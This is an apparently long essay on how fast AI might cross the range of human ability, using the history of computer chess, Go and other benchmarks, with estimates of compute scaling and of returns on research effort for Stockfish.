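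Another possibility is that human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer on which a child's parents have disabled everything except Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it will be extremely slow however fast the computer is. The brain does complicated mathematics in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Weak chess players may use very little of their brain's power on the game and strong players much more, in which case chess would exaggerate how much their brains differ.

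This theory predicts a narrow human range in tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander tested it informally on a single case, driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017 his impression was that self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst and best human drivers, so the range seemed wide there too.

Even if the theory is right about chess, it may not help the narrow-range argument in scientific research, where the argument matters most, because people did not evolve to do science either. Yudkowsky makes this point himself in *My Childhood Role Model*, where he compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made of Jello. If brains are as poorly suited to research as they are to chess, researchers may differ in ability as widely as chess players do.

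Alexander also considered whether uneven abilities could keep a machine's average at a human level for a long time. He accepted that this happens, but found it surprising that the average falls within the human range so often.

His last explanation was that the human range really is wide. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human is still far above every chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and kept the same pace, it would need another 7 or 8 years to reach the village idiot and then 37 or 38 more to reach Einstein.

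Alexander looked for support in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee in points (5 against 2) but smaller as a ratio (a factor of 3 against 5). He also noted that brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread roughly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. These comparisons make a wide human range seem less absurd, but brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence, and the numbers on the zoological scale are invented.

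### Does a bigger brain gain more than a faster computer?

Chess programs might have crossed the human range slowly because they made poor use of extra computing power. Grace raised this possibility in her original essay with a rough calculation. She put the gain from doubling a program's hardware at 30 to 60 Elo points, and the gain from doubling the size of a human brain at about 300. Her estimate for brains works like this:

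1. The standard deviation of human brain size, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average, is about 10%. Multiplying by 1.1 about seven times gives a doubling, so a doubled brain is about seven standard deviations larger.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence. Seven standard deviations of size therefore predict about two of intelligence.
3. Chess ratings have a standard deviation of about 2,000/7, or roughly 300 points. If intelligence is responsible for half of the variation, each standard deviation of intelligence is worth about 150 points, and two are worth 300.

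If that is right, the whole human range is only about seven doublings of brain size, a factor of about 120, compared with 35 to 69 doublings at 30 to 60 points per doubling. An AI that worked like a brain could then cross the range much faster than chess programs did.

The estimate could be higher. Without rounding, the same steps give about 350 points. If "half of the variation" means half of the variance, the correlation between intelligence and chess skill is 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the estimate rises to about 490 points.

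The assumptions are a bigger problem. A correlation doesn't show that larger brains cause higher intelligence. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), which repeats the calculation with slightly different figures, notes that ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and that people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better. The calculation also extends a pattern among ordinary people to a brain seven standard deviations above the average size, far larger than any in the data.

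Extending the pattern to chimpanzees gives an absurd result. A human brain is a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is about 1.7 doublings. At 300 points per doubling, a chimpanzee should play about 500 points below an average human player, at a rating of roughly 1000. That is better than a human beginner, but chimpanzees can't play chess at all. Across species, brain size evidently matters much less than brain design. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in a comment Brundage quotes, pointed out that elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

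Grace's figure for programs also depends on the level of play. Between ratings of 1903 and 2802, Stockfish 8 gained an average of 225 points per doubling, which is not far below her estimate for brains. Matches between copies of one program may exaggerate this gain somewhat. Within the human range, the gap between brains and programs is therefore much smaller than a factor of five or ten.

Doubling a brain's size is more like training a larger AI model than like running a chess program on a faster processor. A faster processor lets a finished program search more positions, while a larger brain also has more neurons to learn with over a lifetime. Redwood Research estimates from brain size that ten times as much training computation would add 3 to 6 standard deviations of IQ. At 150 Elo points per standard deviation, that is 135 to 270 points per doubling of training computation. But its estimate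 from language models' exam results is only about one standard deviation per tenfold increase, or about 45 points per doubling, which is within Grace's range for chess programs. This conversion from exams to chess is very loose.

### Practice and ability

The 800 rating belongs to people who have just learned the rules, and the 2882 rating to a man who has played intensively since childhood. A reader commenting on Grace's essay argues that comparing them reveals little about how much people differ in general intelligence. The reader imagines a language model that has learned from a broad collection of text and is then trained further on British history. The further training greatly improves its answers on that subject, perhaps by as much as 20 years of AI progress would, but hardly changes its general ability. The reader adds that people may choose games like chess for competition because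 practice makes such a difference.

Grace's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the range is due to intelligence. Nearly everyone falls within three standard deviations of average intelligence, a spread of six. At 150 points per standard deviation, that spread is 900 points, or 43% of the range. Programs gained 40 to 50 points a year, so they would have needed 18 to 23 years to cover it, rather than months. Practice and other factors would account for the rest of the range, which is more than half. The estimate is only as reliable as the figure of 150 points per standard deviation, which rests on one author's unexplained guess and Grace's assumption about how much intelligence matters.

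Removing the effect of practice isn't always right, because an AI that replaces a researcher has to match someone with years of training. Trained people also differ widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, in which the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts warns that it isn't clear how much of such gaps comes from general ability and how much from learning or other skills.

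Large differences in results can also come from small differences between minds. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum post, argues that being slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections can let someone solve a research problem far faster. On this view, human achievement varies widely even though human brains differ little, and an AI near Einstein's level could achieve far more after a modest improvement. Chess ratings can't settle this, because they measure results, not the mental differences behind them. But the chess record shows that programmers needed many years to get from professional level to the level of the best human.

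### Recent estimates for language models

People can now use language models to measure the human range by how much more computation an AI needs to move through it. The usual unit is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

Redwood Research estimates in a post that ten times as much effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, with "huge error bars". In a field of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, so an AI would need a little over four tenfold increases to go from the median to the best. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as the post assumes, that would take about three and a half years.

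*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates a narrower range. In its estimate, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, so the 90 points that contain nearly all people correspond to just under two tenfold increases. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, so AI would cross that range in roughly two years. Its author found even this range surprisingly wide, since human heights and weights vary by much less than a factor of 100. The 50-point figure could be wrong by a factor of two. A project that tests AI models on unpublished IQ questions found gains of only 15 to 20 points a year, and at that rate the crossing would take 4.5 to 6 years. The post treats this rate as a lower bound, because AI's abilities are more uneven than a person's and some test items are unusually hard for it.

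The post's method relies on the fact that AI scores on many benchmarks rise along similar curves. A commenter objected that people design benchmarks to be neither too easy nor too hard for current models, so the curves might look the same however fast AI was improving.

Writers also disagree about whether a single scale makes sense. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, opposes ranking animals, people and AI on a single line, on which a narrow AI appears below humans even though it does some things better. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2026) calls this kind of objection a quibble, comparable to denying that a machine can be larger than a human because "largeness" is ill-defined. In the discussion of *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, one participant accepts that a single number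 describes current models badly, but expects AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. A single scale can be adequate for that prediction even if it is too crude to describe an AI in any one year.

These estimates put the crossing at a few years, much longer than the narrow-range argument suggested but much shorter than the crossing in chess. Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated the crossing time. A wide range can still be crossed quickly if inputs grow fast enough. At 70 points per doubling, the chess range is thirty doublings, or nine tenfold increases. Crossing it would take 60 years if inputs doubled every two years, but nine years if they grew tenfold every year.

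## Is chess typical of the problems AI has to solve?

Chess programs grew stronger at an unusually regular rate as computation increased, because chess has several features that most problems lack. The rules are exact, a crude evaluation function is enough to start with, and each extra ply multiplies the work by about the same factor. Go also has exact rules, but no crude evaluation function works well for it, and progress depended much more on new algorithms. Language models share some of these features with chess, but they usually have no exact way to test a plan's consequences.

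### Why search made progress regular

A chess program can calculate exactly what position a sequence of ten moves will produce, because the rules fix the result of every move. Most practical planning has no way to simulate outcomes this exactly. If a planner predicted each step correctly 95% of the time, only about 60% of its ten-step predictions would be right at every step, and looking further ahead would soon stop helping.

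Programmers also had an evaluation function almost ready-made. Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), points out that players had agreed on numerical values for the pieces before anyone programmed a computer to play. Players also had a standard notation and a huge stock of recorded games, so programmers could test any change immediately.

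These features make it possible to write the rate of progress as a formula. Suppose each extra ply multiplies the work by b and adds c rating points, and computers double in speed every T years. Then

points gained per year = c × log 2 / (T × log b)

The rating rises in a straight line as long as b, c and T stay the same. With b at 6, c at 200 and T at 2, it rises by 39 points a year. In practice, c fell as programs grew stronger, while programmers lowered b with better pruning. The line stayed fairly straight partly because these two changes offset each other, and the rules of chess did not guarantee that they would.

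The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on chess programming in 1950, distinguished two types of program. Type A programs examine every move to a fixed depth, while Type B programs pick out a few promising moves, as human players do. Shannon thought Type A programs would be slow and weak. But early Type B programs sometimes discarded the best move, and after a Type A program won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B. They no longer had to work out how people recognise a promising move, and every faster computer made their programs stronger.

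Weather forecasting shows a similar pattern to chess. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with three-day temperature forecasts that are about a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate. Forecasters also start from known equations and improve their results by calculating in finer detail. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation, so exponential growth in computing power produces steady gains.

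### Why Go was different

A Go board has 361 points, and a player can place a stone on almost any empty one. Searching every sequence of six plies in chess means examining 1.8 billion positions, a number that would cover only three plies at the start of a Go game.

Go's larger number of moves alone would have made progress slower than in chess, but not irregular. With alpha-beta pruning and perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 19 in Go and six in chess. If a ply were worth 200 points in both games, faster computers would have raised ratings at a constant rate in each, by 24 points a year in Go and 39 in chess.

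Evaluating positions was the bigger obstacle in Go. All stones are alike, and counting them in the middle of a game reveals very little about who is winning. A group of stones may control a corner or be doomed, depending on a fight that will last dozens more moves. A faster computer could look further ahead, but it still couldn't assess the positions where its search ended.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, estimated in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) that the best Go program was twenty levels behind the world champion, while the best chess program was only about three levels behind Kasparov. He expected Go to require totally different methods from chess, in which a program would divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each one separately.

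Go did require different methods, but not the ones McCarthy had in mind. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by playing the game out from there many times with partly random moves and counting the wins. It needs no evaluation function, because the winner of a finished game is easy to determine. DeepMind then trained neural networks to evaluate positions, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one.

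Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 246 rating points in Go, almost the same as the 242 in chess. But Go programs with similar computing power differed much more in strength than chess programs did. Their ratings were typically about 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 for chess programs. Computing power explained 49% of the variation in Go and 88% in chess, and both percentages probably overstate the effect of hardware.

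It is also unclear whether ideas or hardware held back Go programs. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 question, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, reported that the modern program KataGo reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter credited hardware for most of this apparent software gain, because nobody could have trained a network like KataGo's on the machines of twenty years earlier.

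People had less warning from the trend in Go than in chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. It took about twenty, and Christiano estimates that DeepMind's programs arrived about ten years ahead of the trend.

### Did people choose chess because its progress was smooth?

Christiano chose chess for his question because it has a long history and a clear, consistent measure of performance. Another commenter objected that this makes chess a biased example, because a problem solved by one breakthrough never builds up a long record. Anyone who picks problems with long records will therefore find slow and steady progress. The commenter described a spectrum of problems. At one end, people have known good methods since the early days of computing, and almost all later gains came from hardware. At the other, a single paper cuts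 the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude. The commenter thought measurements of chess are probably useless for predicting general AI unless someone can explain why general AI should lie near chess on this spectrum.

Christiano agreed that board games have long records partly because there is something simple to try at the start. But he knew of very few cases in which one paper made an enormous difference to a problem people already cared about. Usually, he said, researchers had found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. He added that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", so chess is a fair comparison. He recommended studying several fields, since someone who knows the history of many will probably predict a new one better than someone who rejects every comparison as imperfect. He was willing to pay for similar studies of other problems, such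 as factoring large numbers.

Steady, moderate improvement of the kind seen in chess is only one of several patterns of algorithmic progress. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of 113 standard problems in computer science. Algorithms for about half of them had barely improved, those for 30 to 43% had improved at least as fast as computer hardware, and those for 14% had improved dramatically. The 2026 paper also examines how much time programmers can save by accepting approximate answers to 118 problems. It finds no noticeable gain for 85 to 90% of the problems, gains of more than 1,000% a year for several, and anything in between for very few.

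The enormous gains damage Christiano's argument less than they seem to. One of the problems is finding the shortest route through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest. The theoretical gain at a million stops is astronomical. But solving a problem of that size exactly would take centuries, so nobody was relying on exact solutions before the faster method arrived, and no practical measure of performance improved by close to that factor.

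The bias could also run in the opposite direction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports Grace's warning that the fields in her 2013 report, including chess and Go, were "optimistic" examples. She thought that performance probably improves faster on problems with good measures, and that people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast. Clean records would then come from unusually fast fields, not the unusually slow ones the commenter expected, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

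Christiano's remark about little tricks has turned out to be only partly right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested it for language models by removing improvements one at a time and measuring how much extra computation a model then needed. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings together gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined saved only 7.9. Most of the progress came from two larger changes:

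- **The transformer.** This network design, introduced in 2017, replaced an older one called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time.
- **A better balance between model size and data.** Developers learned to spend more of their computation on training text and less on making the model bigger.

Together these account for 88% of the gains the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated from there to the much bigger models of 2023.

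The transformer did not produce a jump as large as those AI Impacts looks for. Its advantage over the LSTM grew as developers trained larger models, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The study estimates an advantage of about 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017. Those budgets were growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the advantage was worth about three years of growth. A single idea can dominate a field's progress, and that progress can still be fairly smooth, if the idea's benefits depend on hardware that becomes available gradually.

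The selection objection defeats the argument that AI progress must be smooth because chess progress was. It is a much weaker objection to Christiano, who treats chess as one case among several. Shannon and other pioneers chose chess before there was any record of progress, but steady improvement later helped the field survive. Ensmenger describes how regular tournament successes were particularly valuable in the 1970s, when funders were cutting support for AI research. Fields without such visible progress may have lost their funding before they could produce a long record.

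### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether chess reveals anything about intelligence in general. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly. Fruit flies have little practical value, but geneticists study them because they produce a new generation in two weeks and a laboratory can cheaply keep thousands of them in a bottle. John McCarthy thought Kronrod might have made the comparison to physicists who complained that he was using their computer for a chess match.

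McCarthy liked the idea but thought that chess programmers had wasted the opportunity. In 1989 he divided them into sportsmen and businessmen, and said that neither group had much reason to publish how its programs worked. He returned to the subject in a book review, Science's *AI as Sport* (1997), written a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. If geneticists had organised races for fruit flies, he wrote, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three human abilities that chess programmers had neglected or given up because raw speed won more games:

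- choosing a few promising moves to examine
- rejecting a move because a similar one failed in a similar position
- dividing the board into regions and thinking about each separately

He imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but existing kinds of programs could not search deeply. To revive the science, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical computers.

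Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, defended chess research in a 1981 interview quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that the early fruit-fly experiments had led to genetic engineering decades later, and he expected chess research to lead to something similar. Ensmenger mostly sides with McCarthy and concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental theoretical insights. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov (2018) agrees that the success of brute force dismayed AI researchers, but writes that AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, has made chess scientifically interesting again.

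McCarthy's complaint matters for takeoff because chess programmers made steady progress partly by avoiding the problems they didn't know how to solve. If general AI depends on solving such problems, the chess record provides little evidence about whether the solutions will come gradually or all at once. But McCarthy may have overestimated how many of them need a deliberate solution. He wrote in 1997 that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and the programs that later beat the best players had no hand-written method for doing it.

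### Crossing times in other tasks

AI Impacts has estimated crossing times for four tasks besides chess, including draughts, the computer game StarCraft, and ImageNet, in which a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows. The draughts figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and the StarCraft figures come from Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). For ImageNet, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measures the time from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

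| Task | Start | End | Years | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Above the human record |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 | About equal to the champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Above the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Strong professional |
| ImageNet | About 2012 | About 2015 | 3 | Trained person |

Several of these dates are questionable. The program Chinook became draughts champion in 1994 without ever beating Marion Tinsley, who drew six games with it and then withdrew because he had cancer. The start date for StarCraft is based on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. It also refers to the original StarCraft, while DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional at StarCraft II. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly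 accepts the complaint that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

ImageNet fits the narrow-range argument far better than chess does. Image-labelling programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then only three to reach the level of a trained one, whereas chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play. But the ImageNet range may be narrow because it stops at a person who has practised labelling photographs, who is not the equivalent of a world chess champion.

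Progress on ImageNet also depended heavily on algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that better algorithms contributed about as much as extra computing power and halved the computation needed for a given result every nine months. In Hippke's comparison of two versions of Stockfish, better software reduced the computation needed by a factor of 32 in eight years, a halving every 19 months. The difference may not be real, since the uncertainty range for image recognition is 4 to 25 months.

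The best-known advance on ImageNet was the neural network AlexNet. In 2012 it mislabelled 16.4% of the images, whereas every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this improvement amounted to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate. But the competition had begun only in 2010, and two years of results are hardly enough to establish that rate.

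Four of the five tasks in the table are games, and they took decades, while the other task took three years. Five cases are too few to tell whether the games took longer because they are games, because AI Impacts measured more of the human range in them, or because programmers began work on them when computers were very weak.

### How much do language models resemble chess programs?

Like chess programs, language models have a simple target and improve regularly with more computation. Developers train a model to predict the next word in existing text, so they have had a usable numerical score from the start, much as chess programmers could add up the value of the pieces. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the avoidable part of the prediction error fell by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in computation.

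Developers of language models have also increased their computing power steadily, but much faster than chess programmers did. The computing power of chess programs grew by a factor of about seven million over the 49 years of the crossing. The computing power of notable AI models grows 4.1-fold a year, a rate that produces the same increase in 11 years.

Elo ratings measure success at chess itself, but a model's prediction error does not directly measure the abilities people care about, such as running a business or designing an experiment. A smooth fall in the error therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in those abilities.

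Language models also lack a perfect simulator for most of their work. But in mathematics and programming, a computer can check a formal proof or run a test, so a system can make many attempts and keep the ones that succeed. This is close to a chess program's position, and extra computation should help in a similar way. A system that has to judge a medical treatment or a political strategy must wait for the result or rely on an imperfect model of the world, whose errors grow with every step the system plans ahead.

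Li and colleagues raise another doubt about how widely the approach will work. A neural network of fixed size can do only limited calculation per answer, so it can only approximate the exact solution to many problems. In their survey, only 40% of the problems had any approximate algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its error, and only about 20% gained much speed from one. They infer that many of the functions AI learns will also lack such guarantees and may be less robust than the exact methods they replace. But classical chess programs never guaranteed a good move either, and they still surpassed every human player. Deeper search made up for many of their errors, but it can do the same for a language model only where there is a reliable way to check the answers.

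## Did a small, steady research effort make the progress smooth?

A small, slowly changing research community probably helped make chess progress look smooth, but it doesn't fully explain the smoothness. From the 1970s to the 2000s, a few dozen small teams wrote most of the programs that competed internationally. Smooth progress under those conditions is weak evidence about a field whose funding and labour multiply within a few years. But one person's idea can most easily cause a jump in a small field, so something else must have kept chess progress steady, most likely faster computers.

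### How many people worked on chess programs?

No one seems to have kept a record of how many people worked on chess programs or how much they spent. In 2021 Christiano offered $100 to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of the total investment over time, alongside the larger prize in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* The replies mostly discussed how to compare old and new programs.

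The longest-running proxy for research effort is the number of programs that entered championships. Six took part in the first American tournament in 1970, according to Communications of the ACM. That count leaves out MIT's Mac Hack, the strongest program of the time, which did not enter. Game AI Forum's *World Computer Chess Championship* lists 13 entrants at the first world championship in 1974, 24 in 1989 and a peak of 30 in 1999. A separate championship for programs on small computers grew from 12 entrants in 1980 to 34 in 1997, according to Game AI Forum's *World Microcomputer Chess Championship*.

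The table compares average attendance with the rate at which the top rating on the Swedish list rose.

| Period | Entrants, world championship | Entrants, microcomputer championship | Rating points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | 23 | 9 | 85 |
| 1991–2000 | 25 | 25 | 47 |
| 2001–2007 | 15 | 18 (2001 only) | 47 |
| 2008–2012 | 10 | – | 57 |
| 2013–2019 | 6 (to 2016) | – | 44 |

Ratings did not rise faster when more programs competed. The microcomputer championship drew almost three times as many programs in the 1990s as in the late 1980s, but the top rating rose only about half as fast. Attendance then fell, and the rating kept rising at the same pace. Either the number of teams mattered little, or attendance is a poor measure of effort. It is certainly a poor measure after 2010, when an online championship began to attract nearly all the strongest programs. According to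 the International Computer Games Association, its anniversary championship in 2024 had only nine entrants. Hundreds of people were contributing to Stockfish alone at the time.

Most teams were small. Jonathan Schaeffer's slides list six members of the group behind Kaissa, the Soviet program that won in 1974, and only one was a chess expert. Frans Morsch wrote the engine of Fritz, the 1995 champion, while others wrote its interface. Robert Houdart said that he developed Houdini, the top-rated program of 2013, by himself. IBM's 2001 paper on Deep Blue has three authors, and the team also had a manager, but people not listed on the paper may have helped with the chips or the supercomputer.

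If each team had one to six members, the 1974 entrants represent 13 to 78 people and the 1999 entrants 30 to 180. The number of entrants grew by about 3.4% a year between those dates, while the computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year. These figures don't measure working hours. Some programmers were hobbyists, while others made a living from their programs. Makers of chess software paid for the microcomputer championships, hoping that a good result would raise sales, according to the Computer History Museum's *Micros Improve and Compete*.

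The data improve greatly after 2013, when the programmer Gary Linscott created Fishtest, a website through which volunteers lend their computers to test changes to Stockfish. In May 2014 it had 744 testers and 52 developers. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* gives 1,130 testers and 162 developers for June 2018, and 2,226 testers and 363 developers for July 2024. These numbers probably include people who had stopped contributing. Stockfish's *Governance and responsibilities* lists only three active maintainers of the main code.

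The computing effort grew faster than the number of people. By April 2015, volunteers had supplied about 250 years of processor time, equivalent to roughly 120 processors running continuously since the launch. By November 2026 the total had passed 20,900 years, equivalent to an average of about 1,800 processors running continuously between those dates.

### What a steady effort conceals

Grace assumed in her 2013 report that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly the same over a few years. On that assumption, she interpreted jumps in progress as having some cause other than a sudden change in effort. But the assumption also limits what we can conclude from smooth progress.

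Two fields could each have 50 researchers and improve by 50 points a year, yet respond differently to more researchers. With ten times as many, one would progress twice as fast and the other ten times as fast. Their records would look identical as long as both kept 50 researchers, so no one could use those records to predict the effect of hiring another 450.

Unlike AI researchers today, chess programmers were in roughly this position until 2013. Grace warned that mature AI would have unprecedented economic value and probably attract matching investment, so past rates of improvement are not strong evidence about later ones. She wanted to know how much progress a year of one person's work produces, but found effort much harder to measure than results. Even when a chess program has a single author, it isn't clear how many hours the author works or how many of the ideas came from other people.

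Christiano asked for investment figures to help predict what would happen if AI did much of the research on AI and the total effort grew enormously. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks.

Steady growth in effort is hardly more informative than constant effort. In American economic data from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the productivity of the economy have a correlation of 0.974. *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, calculates that this correlation makes the 67 years of data only about as useful as three years for separating the effect of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Learning how progress depends on effort requires a field in which effort rose and fell while everything else stayed much the same.

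### Are small fields more likely to jump?

Christiano expects jumps mainly in fields where few people work. In the 2021 exchange with colleagues, he said DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because people had previously invested extremely little in it. Large improvements may go unnoticed for years when few people work on a problem, and one capable team can then find several at once. In a field with many competitors, someone usually finds each improvement soon after it becomes possible, and it adds only a little to what rivals already have. He also argued that new technologies start small and attract more people as they become useful, so progress has usually become smooth by the time a technology is important.

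Christiano's argument implies that chess progress should have come in jumps, because the field consisted of a few dozen small teams. The largest jump, in 2008, fits this well, since it came from Rybka, which was mainly the work of one programmer, Vasik Rajlich. But the rest of the record is much smoother than the argument would predict.

Steady hardware growth could explain the smooth progress, because it makes any jump from software smaller relative to the trend. Suppose software normally adds 25 rating points a year, and one year a new idea makes it add 200. Without hardware progress, that puts programs seven years ahead of the trend. If faster computers add another 25 points every year, the trend is 50 points a year and the unusual year's gain is 225, which puts programs only three and a half years ahead.

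A comparison with Go also suggests that the size of the field did not determine whether progress was smooth. Grace lists 14 Go programs from around 2013, nine by individuals or pairs and five by university groups, so Go teams were about as small as chess teams. A large company later entered each field with far more resources than its rivals. DeepMind's programs moved about ten years ahead of the trend in Go, while IBM's Deep Blue stayed close to the trend in chess, probably because IBM mostly extended a method that already worked, while Go programmers still lacked a good way to evaluate positions.

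Christiano's claim is also hard to test because it depends on how broadly a field is defined. When the Wright brothers built their Flyer, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on balloons and airships. After any jump, someone can define the field narrowly enough that hardly anyone was working in it. If a small group discovered a new route to general AI, defenders of the claim could say that few people had been working on that part of AI research, even though the field as a whole was crowded.

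They could reply that a new approach usually begins worse than the old one and attracts money as it catches up, so observers have time to notice it. The claim is also easier to test for a task than for a technique. Christiano would be surprised by a giant jump on a task where many people had been making slow, steady progress.

By 2020 chess was such a task. Stockfish had more than a thousand testers, yet the clearest jump in its efficiency came that year, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The idea came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and few chess programmers had been working on it. But the top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 44 points in 2020, less than a year of progress at the old rate. The event therefore counts against Christiano's claim if progress is measured by Stockfish's efficiency, but not if it is measured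 by the top rating on the list.

### Measuring the return on research

Stockfish provides the best evidence of how chess progress depends on effort, because Fishtest records how much testing volunteers do each day. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted an idea production function, an equation that economists use to relate research effort to progress:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- **A** is the efficiency of the software. If a new version plays as well as the original with a tenth of the computation, A has risen tenfold.
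- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A is rising, so the left side of the equation is the growth rate of A.
- **I** is the research input, here the number of tests completed on Fishtest per day.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra input speeds up progress at a given moment. At 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. Below 1, it adds less, for example because people duplicate each other's work.
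- **β** (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. At 0, they become no harder.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If efficiency and input both grow at constant rates, the left side stays constant. The rising difficulty on the right side must then cancel the effect of the rising input, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as input. This ratio, r, is the return on research effort.

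The equation also shows that if β is above 0, constant research effort would not produce steady software progress. Each improvement makes the next one harder, so the growth rate of efficiency would keep falling. Research input has to keep growing to hold that rate steady.

The researchers converted the ratings of successive Stockfish versions from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency, which gave them 255 observations. Their statistical model allows for occasional jumps like the one in 2020. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data.

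| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice the testing makes progress 31% faster |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Twice the efficiency makes progress 28% slower |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 | 10% growth in testing yields about 8% growth in efficiency |

By these estimates, ten times as much testing would make Stockfish improve about two and a half times as fast at first. If the extra testing continued, efficiency would eventually be nearly seven times higher than without it, equivalent to roughly 270 rating points on the researchers' conversion. Multiplying the effort would therefore make a large difference, but the full gain would take time.

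The estimated return, r, has a two-standard-error range of about 0.5 to 1.1, so the data can't establish whether it is below 1. If r is above 1, progress could keep accelerating if better software also did the research. A simpler method divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing, which gives 55% / 23%, or about 2.4. The researchers consider this far too high because it assumes Stockfish's efficiency was already growing at its long-run rate. With r at 0.825, testing that grows by 23% a year would eventually support efficiency growth of only 19% a year.

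There is modest evidence that testing has any effect. If it had none, a result this strong would occur about 0.4% of the time. The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations, and it predicted the rest better than a version that ignored testing, by a likelihood ratio of about 16 to 1. They warn that other reasonable assumptions could overturn the finding.

A more basic problem is that progress may also affect testing. Volunteers may lend more computers when Stockfish is improving quickly or when a promising new method appears, and the model's estimate of the effect of testing would then include progress that had another cause. Economists call this endogeneity. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing, such as a rise in electricity prices that makes volunteers switch off their machines. The researchers found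 no suitable variable, and say the bias could make the estimate too high or too low.

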